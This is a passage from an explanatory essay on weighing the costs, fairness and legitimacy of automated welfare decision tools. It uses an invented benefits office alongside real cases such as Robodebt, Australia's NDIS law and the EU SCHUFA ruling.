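A whistleblower reported that frontline officers working on Robodebt could not check the automated result against evidence people had already supplied. According to the minister Bill Shorten's summary of the evidence, the former minister blamed one department, its leaders blamed another, and people there blamed each other. Recipients were also blamed, and internal legal advice seems to have assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income.

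Lehner and Yeo suggest that clinicians could be responsible for following a sound process, whether or not they make the final decision. A clinician would then be responsible for skipping a check she had time to make, but not for every cancer the AI missed. That would be fairer to her, but a patient whose cancer was missed would still need someone to seek compensation from. The clinic is a better choice than the clinician because it can afford to pay and can change how its staff use the AI.

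## Adding up gains and losses that fall on different people

Suppose the invented office fills in its ledger honestly. The tool saves taxpayers £4.84 million a year and costs entitled claimants £1.2 million. If we ignore, for now, the people who were wrongly paid, the net gain is £3.64 million. Someone still has to decide whether the saving makes up for the loss, because the two fall on different people.

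### Compensation that nobody pays

In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that science cannot show whether one person gets more satisfaction from a pound than another does. If he was right, economists could not recommend any change that left even one person worse off.

The Kaldor-Hicks test was a way to avoid comparing a claimant's distress with a taxpayer's relief. In Kaldor's 1939 version, the winners must be able to compensate the losers, and each loser judges how much compensation is enough. The office's taxpayers could do so, because they would be paying £1.2 million out of £4.84 million.

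Hicks asked whether the losers could pay the winners to drop the change. This can give a different answer from Kaldor's test when the losers are poor. Suppose 800 claimants would each want £6,500 to accept a wrongful refusal, but could each pay only £20 to prevent one. Compensating them would cost £5.2 million, but they could raise only £16,000 to stop the change. If the winners' gain falls between those two amounts, the change fails Kaldor's test and passes Hicks's.

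Economists usually give two reasons for not worrying about who gains and who loses from a decision, but neither works well in a benefits office. The first is that gains and losses may even out over many decisions, so that most people end up ahead. But a tool with fixed rules may refuse the same people every time. The second is that, if gains and losses do not even out, taxes and benefits can redistribute money more efficiently than distorting a decision about a road or a computer system can. But the benefit system that is supposed to make up for these people's losses is the one refusing them.

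Paying the compensation is also harder than the test suggests. Suppose officers would have refused 2,800 of the 4,800 entitled people the tool refuses. The other 2,000 lose by the change, while 1,200 people whom officers would have refused now get their money. Compensating the 2,000 losers at £1,500 each would cost £3 million, which the saving easily covers. But the office cannot easily tell them from the other 2,800, because it would need to know what an officer would have done with each file. Paying all 4,800 would cost £7.2 million, more than the tool saves.

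### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that anyone who accepts three modest-looking conditions has to add up people's *utilities*, numbers that represent how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another.

1. Each person's preferences between risky options are consistent, in the sense that the person ranks gambles by their average utility.
2. Whoever decides for society ranks gambles in the same consistent way.
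3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the person deciding for society.

These conditions imply that society ranks options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. By the third condition, society's score for an option can depend only on the individuals' scores. By the first two, every score is an average over possible outcomes, so a 50-50 gamble must score halfway between its two outcomes, both for each person and for society. Only a weighted sum of the individuals' scores always meets both requirements.

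The second condition is the most disputed. Suppose the office has one emergency payment and two equally needy claimants. Paying either is equally good, so a decider who is consistent in Harsanyi's sense must think a coin toss is no better than paying the first claimant. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives both claimants a chance. Someone who agrees with Diamond might prefer officers who make scattered mistakes over a tool that always refuses the same people, even if both refuse the same number.

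The theorem also does not determine the weights. A utility scale has no natural unit, so one claimant's utilities would describe the same preferences if we multiplied them all by ten. Setting the weights requires comparing utilities between people, which Robbins thought science could not do.

One reply is that people make such comparisons all the time. For example, an officer might call a claimant facing eviction before one with savings. Analysts cannot avoid these comparisons by leaving out weights, because adding up unweighted pounds treats each pound as equally important. That is fair only if a pound matters as much to a claimant as to a taxpayer.

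### Weights based on income

A *distributional weight* is a number by which an analyst multiplies one group's gains and losses before adding them to others'. The usual way to set it is to assume that everyone gets the same utility from the same income, and that an extra pound adds less as people get richer. The speed at which it adds less is written η (eta), which economists call the elasticity of marginal utility. The weight is:

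(reference income ÷ group's income)^η

The UK government's Green Book uses the median income of the whole population as the reference and sets η at 1.3. Analysts first adjust incomes for household size, because £12,000 gives a family of four a lower standard of living than it gives someone living alone.

Suppose the taxpayer who benefits from the office's saving has the median income of £36,000, and the claimant has £12,000. The taxpayer's income is three times the claimant's.

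| η | Weight on claimants' losses | Weighted loss (£ million) | Net result (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.20 | +3.64 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.60 | +1.24 |
| 1.3 | 4.17 | 5.01 | −0.17 |
| 1.5 | 5.20 | 6.24 | −1.40 |

The tool breaks even at a weight of 4.03, or an η of about 1.27. With η at 1.3, it would also break even if claimants' incomes were about £12,300 instead of £12,000, and a survey of claimants could easily be off by that much. On these figures the weighted gains and losses are nearly equal, so reporting only "a net loss" would mislead people. Under the Green Book, analysts must show the weighted and unweighted results together, and they may test a range of incomes.

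The answer also depends on whether the people who were wrongly paid are counted, because many of them are poor too. If they all count, at the same weight as entitled claimants, the break-even weight falls to 2.02. If only the one-third who were paid through honest mistakes count, the break-even weight is 3.03, and at η = 1 the tool's benefits exceed its costs by just £40,000.

Savings need weights as well. If the office spent its £4.84 million on higher payments to people on £12,000, the gains and losses would have the same weight and the tool would show a gain at any η. An office that promises to spend the money this way should be able to show that it has done so.

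Income weights can count the same thing twice. If the £1,500 harm consists of debts and missed rent that come out of the claimant's own income, weighting it makes sense. But if an analyst measured the harm in wellbeing and converted it into pounds at one national rate, an income weight would exaggerate the harm, because a given loss of wellbeing already has the same value for rich and poor at that rate.

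### Which value governments use

The UK Treasury uses two different values of η, which measures how quickly an extra pound matters less as people get richer. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting sets η at 1.0. Discounting uses η because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The guidance cites estimates of 1.3, from Layard and colleagues in 2008, and 1.5, from Groom and Maddison in 2018.

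HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) gives 1 as the value of η, the elasticity of marginal utility, currently used for discounting. The discount rate of 3.5% is the sum of 0.5% for impatience, η times expected income growth of 2%, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. If η were 1.3, the value the government uses for welfare weights, the rate would be 4.1%, and £1,000 in five years would count as £818 today instead of £842.

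The difference may be justified, since comparing a rich and a poor household today is not quite the same as comparing two generations. But an analyst in the invented office would find a net gain using η from the discounting guidance and a net loss using η from the chapter on weights. Layard and colleagues inferred η from surveys of how happy people on different incomes said they were, and their combined estimate was 1.26 before rounding. At that value, the tool produces a net gain of about £50,000.

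In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing regulations, to let US federal agencies weight costs and benefits by income too, with an η of 1.4. That value would put the invented office's net loss at about £0.75 million. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and bring back the 2003 version, under which agencies should describe who gains and who loses but have no weighting formula.

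### Priority to the worst off

Income weights assume that everyone's wellbeing counts equally and that money does more for the wellbeing of the poor. The philosopher Derek Parfit described the view that a given improvement in wellbeing matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Someone who accepts this view and also thinks money does more for the poor would multiply the two weights. With η at 1 and an extra weight of 1.5 for people as badly off as the claimants, the total weight would be 4.5, and the invented office's tool would show a net loss.

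A stricter rule, *maximin*, picks the option whose worst-off person does best. John Rawls argued for a principle of this kind for the basic institutions of a society, not for single decisions by an office. Here it produces a tie, because the worst-off person under either option is someone wrongly refused who loses £1,500. Choosing the option with fewer such people would break the tie in favour of the officers, who wrongly refuse 4,000 people, compared with 4,800 for the tool. The result would be the same even if the tool saved £4 billion, or if it paid the other 75,200 entitled people a month earlier.

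Applying maximin to group averages instead of individuals can reverse the answer. The tool may wrongly refuse more entitled claimants but still leave them better off on average, because it pays the rest faster.

Institutions that ration scarce things have tried several forms of priority. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, draws on the political theorist Jon Elster to distinguish three rules that depend on people's welfare. Suppose the invented office has one emergency payment to give, and scores each applicant's welfare out of 100 with and without it:

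| Applicant | Without the payment | With it | Gain | Rule that chooses this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant whose debts are too large for the payment to prevent eviction | 10 | 15 | 5 | Greatest need |
| Tenant who could clear the arrears and stay | 30 | 70 | 40 | Greatest gain |
| Student with some savings | 75 | 85 | 10 | Best outcome |

Most of the US homelessness system prioritizes the people in greatest need, as do schemes that give organs from deceased donors to the sickest patients. Battlefield medics prioritize those who would gain the most from treatment, and some selective state schools prioritize the students likely to have the best outcomes. Das does not think any of these rules is best everywhere. Transplanting organs into less sick patients earlier might save more life overall, but it would leave the sickest feeling that society had abandoned them.

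Researchers can measure the *price of fairness*, which is the total benefit lost by following such a rule instead of maximising the total. Das reports that in work with Nguyen and Garnett this price was often lower for the greatest-gain rule than for serving the most vulnerable first, which may help explain why emergency medicine uses the greatest-gain rule.

People who apply a rule can bring in their own ideas of who deserves help. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided which kidney patients would get dialysis, and it relied heavily on the patients' economic status as a measure of social worth. A tool trained on the committee's decisions would have reproduced that preference.

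### A limit on one person's loss

Spread over 30 million taxpayers, £4.84 million is about 16p each. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that we should compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. A taxpayer who goes without 16p has a weaker complaint than a claimant who loses £1,500, however many taxpayers there are.

This is a good argument against harming a few people to save everyone else pennies. In the benefits office, though, keeping the officers harms people too. Each of the 1,200 entitled people whom the officers would refuse and the tool would pay has as strong a complaint as each of the 2,000 who would lose by the change. Comparing complaints one at a time ends in a tie, and it is hard to see how to break it without counting people.

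The strength of a claimant's complaint also depends on whether we consider it before or after the decision. Beforehand, an entitled claimant who knows nothing special about their own case faces a 6% chance of wrongful refusal instead of 5%. The extra percentage point costs them £15 on average, which is a much weaker complaint than one about £1,500 but still far stronger than one about 16p. For the irregular workers whom the tool wrongly refuses 20% of the time, the extra risk costs £225 on average.

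A simpler version of the idea is a cap, such as a rule that no wrongful refusal may cost a claimant more than £2,000. Since neither officers nor tools can avoid all errors, the office would have to meet the cap by reducing the damage that errors do, perhaps by paying people provisionally while they appeal. (Some people go further and treat a claimant's entitlement as a right that no saving can override.)

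Any cap has an arbitrary cutoff, since a loss of £2,010 triggers it and one of £1,990 does not. But the office can work out what the cap costs for each person it protects. If provisional payments cost £1 million a year and kept 100 people below the limit, the office would be spending £10,000 on each of them. People who disagree about philosophy may still agree on whether that is too much.

### Scoring options without prices

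Some organisations don't want to put a price on an eviction or on privacy, so they use *multi-criteria analysis* instead. The analyst lists the options and the criteria, scores each option on each criterion from 0 to 100, gives each criterion a weight, and adds up each option's weighted scores.

An analyst might give each of five criteria for the invented office 20 points. The tool is better on handling cost, wrongful payments and waiting time. Officers are better on wrongful refusals and on having a person who can explain the decision. If the better option gets full marks on each criterion and the other gets none, the tool wins by 60 to 40. But handling cost and wrongful payments both cost the office money. If the analyst merges them into one criterion and gives each of the resulting four criteria 25 points, the result is a tie at 50 each, even though the tool and the officers perform as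 before.

The weight on a criterion must also reflect both how much it matters in general and how far apart the options are on it. Otherwise wrongful refusals would get the same weight whether the options differed by 800 wrongly refused people or by eight.

Giving points to criteria still implies prices. If the analyst gives 30 points to handling cost, where the gap is £3.8 million, and 40 points to wrongful refusals, where the gap is 800 people, then 800 refusals are worth four-thirds of £3.8 million, or about £6,300 each. The method is useful because people may find it easier to give points than to name a price, and it keeps criteria such as privacy in the table. But its users should work out the implied prices and ask whether they believe them.

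### A separate score sheet for each stakeholder

Ordinary multi-criteria analysis uses a single list of criteria, which gives whoever writes the list a lot of influence. Cathy Macharis, a Belgian transport researcher, developed *multi-actor multi-criteria analysis* to give each stakeholder group its own list. The analyst identifies the options and the stakeholders, then turns each group's stated aims into criteria, which the group weights itself. The analyst scores each option against these criteria and ranks the options for each group. Finally, the groups compare the rankings, often with equal weight for each group, and discuss where they conflict.

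The invented office could use this to compare three arrangements, including the one in which the tool approves claims and officers decide everything it would refuse. These scores are made up:

| Stakeholder | Officers decide all | Tool decides all | Tool approves, officers decide the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance managers | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| Claimants | 40 | 30 | 75 |
| Staff | 80 | 10 | 45 |
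| Average | 43 | 43 | 63 |

The third arrangement has the best average, although only one group ranks it first. The table also shows which groups would object to each option and how strongly, which the average alone does not.

Giving each group equal weight is no more neutral than counting heads, because the result depends on how the analyst divides people into groups. Splitting staff into officers and supervisors, for example, would double the staff's influence. Groups can also exaggerate, as when a union that expects a compromise gives the tool 0 although its sincere score is 10.

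### Building the compromise into the tool

Macharis's method helps people choose an arrangement before anyone uses it. Researchers have also tried to put several stakeholders' preferences into the software that recommends what to do in each case. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, set out a framework for this, which works roughly as follows:

1. Train a model on past cases to predict the outcome of each possible action.
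2. For each stakeholder, write or learn a function that gives every combination of action and outcome a reward between 0 and 1, which can vary with the facts of the case.
3. Multiply the rewards by the predicted probabilities to get each stakeholder's expected reward from each action.
4. Apply a range of compromise rules, such as the highest total reward or the highest reward for the least satisfied stakeholder.
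5. Test each rule on held-back cases against measures such as accuracy, profit and fairness, weight the measures, and choose the rule with the best overall score.
6. Use that rule to recommend an action in each new case.

The fourth step matters most when stakeholders' interests conflict. Suppose the invented office thinks a claimant has a 60% chance of being entitled, and could pay in full, pay half while it checks, or refuse. With some invented rewards, the expected rewards are:

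| Action | Office | Claimant | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Pay half and check | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.36 | 0.62 |
| Refuse | 0.88 | 0.20 | 1.08 | 0.20 |

The office would refuse the claim if it considered only its own interests. Choosing the highest total reward means paying in full, and maximin means paying half. Vineis and colleagues also include a third rule, which multiplies the rewards together and also favours paying in full here (0.48 against 0.46). All of these decisions use the same prediction.

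Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on loans from the American company Lending Club. The lender could grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the borrower could repay in full, in part or not at all. The stakeholders were a bank, an applicant and a regulator who cared about financial stability and access to credit. Rules that followed only the prediction or a single stakeholder tended to be more accurate, while the compromise rules did better on fairness measures, such as whether different groups got loans at similar rates. The compromise rules also recommended a wider range of actions.

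More training data and a stronger predictive model raised accuracy and profit for the rules with a single goal, but helped the other measures much less. They did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared. Making the stakeholders more selfish increased the conflict between performance and fairness. The selfish bank valued only loans it expected to recover in full, and the selfish applicant wanted a loan whatever the chance of repaying it.

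The second test used data from a randomised trial of home visits to support infants' development. The options were to visit a family or not, the outcome was the child's cognitive test score, and the stakeholders were a healthcare provider, a policymaker and a parent. The test was mainly meant to show that the framework could handle a continuous outcome and reveal how the benefits of treatment were spread across patients.

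No bank, borrower or parent took part in either test. The researchers wrote the reward functions themselves, based on assumptions about what each kind of stakeholder would want, and added random noise. They say that rewards should ideally come from real stakeholders or measurements of real effects, and that rewards designed without either could misrepresent underprivileged people in particular. They also assume that people report their preferences honestly, so the framework does not protect against exaggeration.

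Another problem is that the fifth step scales the scores for each measure so that the best rule in the test gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Adding one very bad rule to the test can therefore shrink the gaps between the others on one measure and change which of them wins overall. Someone also still has to decide how much weight to give profit relative to fairness. The framework usefully makes that choice visible but does not provide a way of making it.

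### Asking claimants about speed and accuracy

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025) provides some evidence of how badly an outsider might guess claimants' preferences. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan asked people in the United States and Britain whether a public servant or an AI program should decide a welfare claim, when the AI was faster but wrongly refused more people. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

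In the British study, which was about Universal Credit, the public servant took four weeks, and the AI was up to three weeks faster but made up to 20% more wrongful refusals. The 739 people who answered for themselves, 47% of whom were claimants, would on average accept 5 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved. In the American study, the public servant took eight weeks, and the 506 people who answered for themselves would accept only 2.4 points for each week.

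In every combination of speed and accuracy, claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants to let the AI decide. The average gap was modest, at 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain. British participants overall slightly preferred a public servant even when the AI was equally fast and accurate, with an average answer of 45.4. Telling people that a claimant could appeal to a public servant made no significant difference.

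These exchange rates are hard to apply to the invented office. Its tool's rate of wrongful refusals is one percentage point higher than the officers', which amounts to 20% more wrongful refusals, and participants who read that an AI made "5% more false rejections" could have understood it either way. If they took it to mean percentage points, the tool's extra point is worth about a day and a half of waiting at the British rate. If they took it to mean a relative increase, the tool would have to be four weeks faster at the British rate, and more than eight at the American one, to make up for this.

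The other participants in each study guessed how the opposite group would answer. In Britain they earned 3p for each guess within five points of that group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide by 4.2 points. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Dong and colleagues found no evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits, knew claimants or expected to claim soon.

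In the American study, both groups guessed wrong, claimants by 4.8 points and non-claimants by 6.4, but the study had fewer claimants and did not pay participants for accurate guesses.

A third study, of 800 Americans, half of them claimants, helps explain the difference. Participants chose between pairs of AI programs and saw the actual waiting times and refusal rates, which removed the ambiguity about percentages. Claimants gave accuracy nearly as much weight as non-claimants did, but gave speed only about half as much.

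This casts doubt on the £5 a week at which the invented office's analyst valued faster payment. If that £5 came from asking non-claimants, and claimants value speed half as much, the gain from faster payment is only about £0.75 million, and entitled claimants lose about £0.45 million overall instead of gaining slightly. Survey answers do not convert neatly into pounds, but halving the figure is a reasonable test of the result.

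Averaging a whole population's answers also hides the gap between claimants and non-claimants. If one person in five is a claimant and the groups differ by 5.9 points, the average is 1.2 points from what non-claimants want and 4.7 points from what claimants want. A government that set its tool by this average would be following non-claimants fairly closely. Non-claimants have a legitimate interest, because they pay for the system and may need it themselves. But an office that wants to know how much waiting or a wrongful refusal harms claimants should ask claimants and report their answers separately.

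## Objections to deciding by weighing

Some critics think a total of gains and losses is the wrong basis for certain decisions. Asking claimants how much a wrongful refusal hurts them would improve the invented office's figures, but it would not answer this objection.

### Decisions without a right answer

The office can count a tool's errors only because its cases have right answers. A claimant either earned less than the limit or did not. Officials also make *evaluative* decisions, such as whether an excuse is reasonable or how much support a disabled person needs. Two careful officials can disagree about these without either making a mistake.

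The philosopher Scott Robbins, in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), argues that nobody should delegate them to machines. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. No fact shows that an evaluative decision is correct, so we judge it by the considerations behind it.
2. Whoever makes the decision must therefore be able to give those considerations and answer for them.
3. Current AI cannot give them, and it lacks the moral agency to answer for anything.
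4. So machines should not make evaluative decisions.

If these decisions have no right answers, the tool has no error rate, so the office cannot calculate its expected cost. The office could measure how often the tool agrees with its officers, but that would only show how well the tool copies them.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes a similar case against AI judges. Even a system that accurately predicted a good judge's ruling would rely on correlations, for example in the syntax of legal texts, rather than the kind of rationale a valid judgment needs.

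The best reply is that people often fail the same test. An officer may reject an excuse on a hunch and write the reason afterwards, and a colleague may accept the same excuse. Cox (2026), writing in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that human judges cannot provide the kind of explanation that people demand of machines, so the demand does not favour them. The claim that AI cannot give reasons has also weakened, since a language model will now write reasons for any decision on request, though, like the officer's, they may not be the reasons that produced the decision.

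This doesn't show that the machine should decide. Cox adds that uncertainty about values undermines the claim that machines make better decisions, presumably because people must agree on what a good decision is before they can count good ones. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) likewise think it far too optimistic to infer from bad human decisions that machines will make better decisions about people.

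The strongest part of Robbins's argument is the demand that someone answer for the decision. A tribunal can question an officer, who may admit a mistake or lose the job over it. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, report that most critics who have considered the matter hold a human being responsible for a machine's actions. An office could meet Robbins's demand by making a named official answerable for every rule its tool applies, provided the official can make the necessary judgments in advance.

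### Australia's disability insurance law

Australia has just legislated for something like this in its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. A 2026 bill proposed letting computer programs make "evaluative determinations", which iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* describes as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The bill has since passed and received Royal Assent, according to the NDIS Commission, which regulates providers.

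The safeguards narrow wording that seems to allow what Robbins opposes. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the chief executive of the agency running the scheme must first write a procedure listing circumstances and the outcome that always follows from each. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect. In the memorandum's example, circumstances A to D always mean yes, E to H always mean no, and a person decides everything else.

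Some of this work requires judgment in law but not in practice. The chief executive must be "satisfied" that someone claimed a payment on time, which just means comparing two dates. The agency processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day, far too many to check by hand. The law itself opens mostly payment provisions to automation, along with the grouping of supports in a person's plan. The minister can add other provisions through an instrument that Parliament can disallow.

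So a person still evaluates, but only once for everybody, and can give reasons for the rule and answer for it. This doesn't help the unusual applicant who fits circumstance E and should be approved. Lawmakers grant discretion so that officials can depart from the usual answer, and a rule that always produces a refusal removes that discretion, as the payment software did for Australian job seekers.

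Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) raised this problem in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, before the bill passed. They argued that a program can check a database to see whether someone is a citizen, but if a benefit is for citizens at risk of poverty, a person has to judge the risk. They proposed a general ban on automating discretion, with an exception where the result clearly benefits the person affected.

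Critics also objected to a rule that only the chief executive can replace a program's decision, and cannot delegate that power. If programs got one payment claim in 10,000 wrong, the chief executive would have to replace 66 decisions a day. Applicants do have another remedy, because they keep any rights of review they would have had against a human decision.

The bigger worry is that a minister might add more decisions to the list. The University of Technology Sydney (2026) warned that the bill would allow programs to decide a person's support needs. According to the memorandum, the government left the planning provisions off the list because it had not yet worked out whether or how to automate them. That caution is reassuring for 2026, but it doesn't bind a later minister, who need only be satisfied that automating an evaluative decision is "appropriate".

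Since November 2025, assessors of older Australians' aged care needs have had to use the Integrated Assessment Tool, which turns the information they collect into a level of funding. They cannot change the result, even if they consider it clinically wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called the tool unreasonable and unfair and recommended letting assessors correct its results, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian.

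iTnews reports 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions. That number says little about how often the tool is wrong, because it comes without the total number of assessments or the results of the reviews. Even with those figures, the dispute would be between an assessor's judgement and a formula, with no independent right answer to check them against.

### A right to a human decision

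Other critics would object to a tool even if it always decided exactly as a good official would. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that leaving high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity whether or not the AI reaches the same conclusions as experts. One way to set out the argument is:

1. Some people make decisions within relationships that carry obligations, such as a judge's to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient.
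2. Part of the obligation is to take on the moral weight of the decision.
3. A machine cannot do that.
4. So handing the decision to a machine degrades both the person it is about and the person who gave it up.

The harm does not depend on the outcome, so it would not appear in the office's table of wrongful refusals and wrongful payments. An analyst could try to assign it a value, but Susienka argues that the official owes the claimant something, and putting a value on the failure to provide it doesn't remove the obligation.

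In practice, though, a claimant with a right to a human decision may get very little human attention. Overworked staff also refuse people and keep them waiting. Under amendments to the Australian law listed in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), a request for an early reassessment of someone's support counts as refused if the agency has not decided it within 90 days. Nobody has to consider the request or give a reason. The amendment does help people in one respect, because they can then ask for a review instead of waiting indefinitely. The law also gives the agency 90 days instead of 21 to decide whether an applicant can join the scheme.

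The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubts that the usual arguments justify a right to a human decision and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better. On this view, a claimant should be able to insist on a good decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. This answers people who want a human decision because they expect it to be more accurate or fairer, but not Susienka, who objects even when the machine decides well.

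The invented office could respect a fairly strong version of the right at modest cost. Having an officer decide every claim the tool would refuse costs £960,000 a year, about a quarter of the £3.8 million saved on handling. Having officers decide the other 76,000 claims too would cost another £3 million, and few people will feel degraded when a program pays them promptly. Limiting the right to refusals also fits the exception Brennan and colleagues proposed.

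Survey answers like those Dong and colleagues collected suggest that many people would trade a human decision for a faster one. That is evidence against calling the right to a human decision absolute, but a right is also supposed to protect people who disagree with the average.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The 1995 Data Protection Directive contained a similar provision. Article 22 allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the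 decision.

Parliaments can hand benefit decisions to software without breaking Article 22, as long as they provide safeguards. In those cases, the right under Article 22 is closer to a right to reach a person after the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice made the article harder to avoid in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked the agency how it had calculated the score, it explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

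In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's decision counted, the agency could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not produced. The court also read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not the person objects.

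This matters for an office whose staff review the tool's decisions only nominally. If the invented office were in the EU, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the 21,600 refusals its officers have no time to check would count as the tool's decisions, whoever signed them. The court did not say how much checking would be enough.

In February 2025 the same court ruled in a case against another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

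Lawmakers, however, have been moving towards allowing more automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed recasting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. Its draft also allowed them under the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. Britain kept the EU rule after Brexit but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make most solely automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are tighter for sensitive data such as health records.

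### Opting out when there is no real alternative

Consent and opt-outs don't always respect both the people who want a human decision and those who don't, because the human option may be much slower. If an office offers a decision from the tool today or from an officer in eight weeks, a claimant whose rent is due on Friday will choose the tool, even if they would prefer an officer.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, gives a reason to distrust choices like this. When someone accepts a recommendation, complies with it or fails to appeal, they can look as if they have made a meaningful choice, although the system had already framed the possibilities. Ji thinks the danger is greatest for disadvantaged people, who are least able to bear the consequences if the path they are steered towards turns out badly. Ji uses *opting* to mean facing up to a major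 life choice, not opting out of a system, but much of the argument carries over.

The claimant may still be choosing sensibly, and taking the fast option away would make her worse off. But her choice isn't evidence that she thinks a human decision is unimportant. The office made the alternative bad by letting the queue grow to eight weeks, so it can't use her consent to justify leaving the queue alone.

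People also need to know a tool is involved before they can avoid it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 US federal memorandum that required agencies to provide notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal for their AI systems. Its April 2025 replacement kept human oversight and appeal but dropped the notice and the opt-out.

Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish an agency's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework, for instance, directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly creates no enforceable right. Australia's disability law has a similar weakness. When the agency must send notice of a decision, it must mention that a program made the decision, but the decision remains valid if the agency fails to do so.

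From 10 December 2026, another Australian rule will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that programs make or substantially help to make, according to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026). Someone who reads the policy carefully will learn that a tool exists, but not that it refused her claim. A bill that the MP Kate Chaney introduced in September would require government agencies to notify each person, explain the decision and guarantee a review. It was still before the House of Representatives in November, according to the Vietnamese report Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

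### Limits that no total may breach

A different objection targets the adding up itself:

1. Refusing someone the money they are legally entitled to is a wrong, as well as a loss.
2. Small gains to other people cannot justify a serious wrong to one person, however many people gain.
3. In a sum, enough small gains will outweigh any loss.
4. So a sum should not settle whether to impose the wrong.

The philosopher Robert Nozick called limits of this kind "side constraints", meaning that they restrict what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal and are not goals to trade off. Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over collective aims.

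A workable limit has to forbid something the office can avoid. The officers wrongly refuse 4,000 people a year, so a limit that forbade every wrongful refusal would rule out the officers as well as the tool, and the office would have to pay everyone who applied.

Some limits apply to how the office behaves, and it could promise, for example, never to claim a debt without evidence, whatever the savings. The exact wording of such a limit matters. Under the amended Australian disability law, the agency must tell participants that a debt exists and why, give them 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover it. But Robodebt also gave people a chance to respond. A rule requiring the government to prove a person's income in each fortnight before demanding money would have stopped it.

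Other limits apply to risk. For example, the office could rule out every arrangement that gives any identifiable group of entitled claimants more than a 10% chance of wrongful refusal, then choose the one with the best total from those left.

The tool that refuses 20% of entitled irregular workers would fail, but the office could send those workers' claims to officers and let the tool decide the rest. If 80% of irregular workers who apply are entitled, the same share as among other claimants, officers would handle 12,500 claims a year at an extra cost of £475,000. Officers would wrongly refuse 500 irregular workers, and the tool would wrongly refuse 2,800 other people. The total of 3,300 is lower than with the tool alone (4,800) or officers alone (4,000).

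Ordinary weighing would also support this change, because it prevents 1,500 wrongful refusals, each of which costs the office and the claimant a combined £1,700. The limit helped only by making someone look at irregular workers separately.

Limits and weighing lead to different decisions when obeying the limit costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the tool wrongly refuses 7% of entitled people in a group, officers wrongly refuse 5%, and the limit is 6%. For every 1,000 entitled people in the group, the office must send 1,250 claims to officers. Leaving aside wrongful payments, that costs £47,500 and prevents 20 wrongful refusals, or £2,375 each. An office that pays this is treating the 6% as a limit, but one that will pay no more than £1,700 per refusal prevented is still weighing, even if its policy document calls the 6% a limit.

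Many people would accept the extra £675. Hardly anyone would pay £2 million to prevent one wrongful refusal, since the same money could prevent much worse harm to other people. So most people who believe in limits on risk will drop them when the cost is high enough, and deciding how high looks a lot like weighing. Limits on conduct are easier to treat as absolute. An office that lacks evidence for a debt can always decline to claim it, and it loses at most the money it could not prove it was owed.

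### Who picks the numbers

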